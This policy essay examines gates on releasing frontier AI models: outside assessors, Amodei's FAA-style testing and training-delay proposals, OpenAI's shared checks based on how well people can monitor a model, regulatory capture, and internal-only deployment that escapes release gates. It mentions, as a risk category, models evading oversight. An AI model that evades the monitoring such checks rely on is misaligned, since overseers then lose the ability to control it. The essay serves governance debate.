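The best evidence so far is about outsiders' power to see private information and publish what they find. METR saw private figures, found that the public wording left out something important, and could report it. Governments have used the powers to delay and forbid releases, but there is no public case of an outsider stopping a model because it missed a safety standard that the company knew in advance. Nobody yet knows whether an outside gatekeeper would make better decisions in a close case. Companies could find out fairly easily by having their assessors write down before each launch whether they would release the model, and publishing the answers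 six months later. If the assessors never disagreed with the company, giving them a veto would change little.

### What Amodei and OpenAI propose

In mid-2026, Amodei argued for a stronger government role in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared powerful models to aircraft and called for an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could be officials or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. After testing, the government could block or reverse a model's release.

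The FAA is an awkward example of an outside check because it delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing's own employees. The private testers Amodei describes could also face pressure from AI companies if those companies chose and paid them. A regulator could reduce that pressure by assigning the testers.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed intervening earlier, by giving the government power to block risky training. It also proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause. The essay also announced a delay to Anthropic's own pretraining. That delay depends on the company's judgement, while the proposed law would bind its rivals as well.

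OpenAI also published a proposal on the same day. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary by the site ai-today.org, describes a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, and one sign of reaching the limit would be the model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. OpenAI argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind, the problem described in models of AI races.

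OpenAI did not specify where the first limit would be, what would count as passing, who would review the evidence or who could require a pause, so the proposal is a long way from a working gate. If each company reviewed its own evidence, it would still make the final decision, even under a shared limit. Perplexity would only trigger the check. A model that predicts text very well can be easy or hard to monitor, so reviewers would need a separate test for monitoring.

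### Capture, politics and foreign rivals

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules meant to control it, usually to the disadvantage of smaller competitors. The suspicion is reasonable because the two leading companies are proposing the rules, and testing that costs Anthropic little could be a serious expense for a start-up.

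A compute threshold would exempt most small developers, and a required wait before using a much stronger model in research would restrict the leading companies first. The risk of capture is probably greater in the details of the rules. For example, if OpenAI's monitoring check relied on reading a model's written reasoning, it could favour companies whose models reason that way over a rival with a different but equally safe design. Reviewers could look for this bias by applying the check to models with different designs.

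Another weakness of a compute threshold is that better methods can make a model dangerous without more computing. OpenAI kept its *Preparedness Framework* partly because the framework does not depend on the legal thresholds.

Governments can also abuse the power to block releases. An administration could delay a model from a company that had criticised it, or quickly approve one from a friendly company. Amodei wanted the blocking power to cover only the four listed risks and to include protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". No such limits were visible in the June withdrawal. There is no public evidence that it was politically motivated, but the secrecy around the government's testing would make favouritism hard to detect. It would be easier to detect if the government published the pass mark beforehand and its reasons after each refusal, and knowing the pass mark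 would also help companies prepare.

The objection about foreign rivals is stronger if the gate delays research as well as public release. If every American model reached the public 30 days later, American companies would lose, once, about a month of their lead over Chinese companies, which has averaged seven months. Their research could continue at the same speed. Keeping new models out of research would set them back further, because each generation would take longer to develop. In Gould and Bostock's simulation, a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. If Chinese developers did not wait, and if the simulation is roughly right, that would use up more than half of the American lead. That risk is a good reason to seek an agreement that includes China, but a weak argument against a month of testing before public release.

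### Models that never reach a release gate

A company can avoid a release gate by not releasing the model, and still use it to write code and design experiments that help build its successor faster. For example, METR's data included models that Anthropic never released, dated by when most employees could use them.

Existing rules cover internal deployment thinly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", for risks that come from a model evading oversight. SB 53 requires large developers to send California regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the state can't stop that use. Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model and may not publish the results, so only OpenAI and its board committee would learn the details of anything alarming it found.

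A stricter release gate could make this worse. If Larkfield has to wait three months to sell a model but can use it in research immediately, the wait costs it revenue without slowing its progress, and the public knows less about what its best model can do. Larkfield might decide that the research advantage is worth more than the sales and never submit the model at all.

Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait and a power to block training would close much of this gap, since both apply before a release, but they would be harder to enforce. A regulator can check whether a model is on sale by visiting a website, but needs access logs, computing records or people inside the company to find out whether employees are using it. Reading internal messages and talking to employees are two of the likelier ways to discover that a team had started using a model early. OpenAI's assessors cannot read internal messages,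 and they have to involve the company before a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on the approved list.
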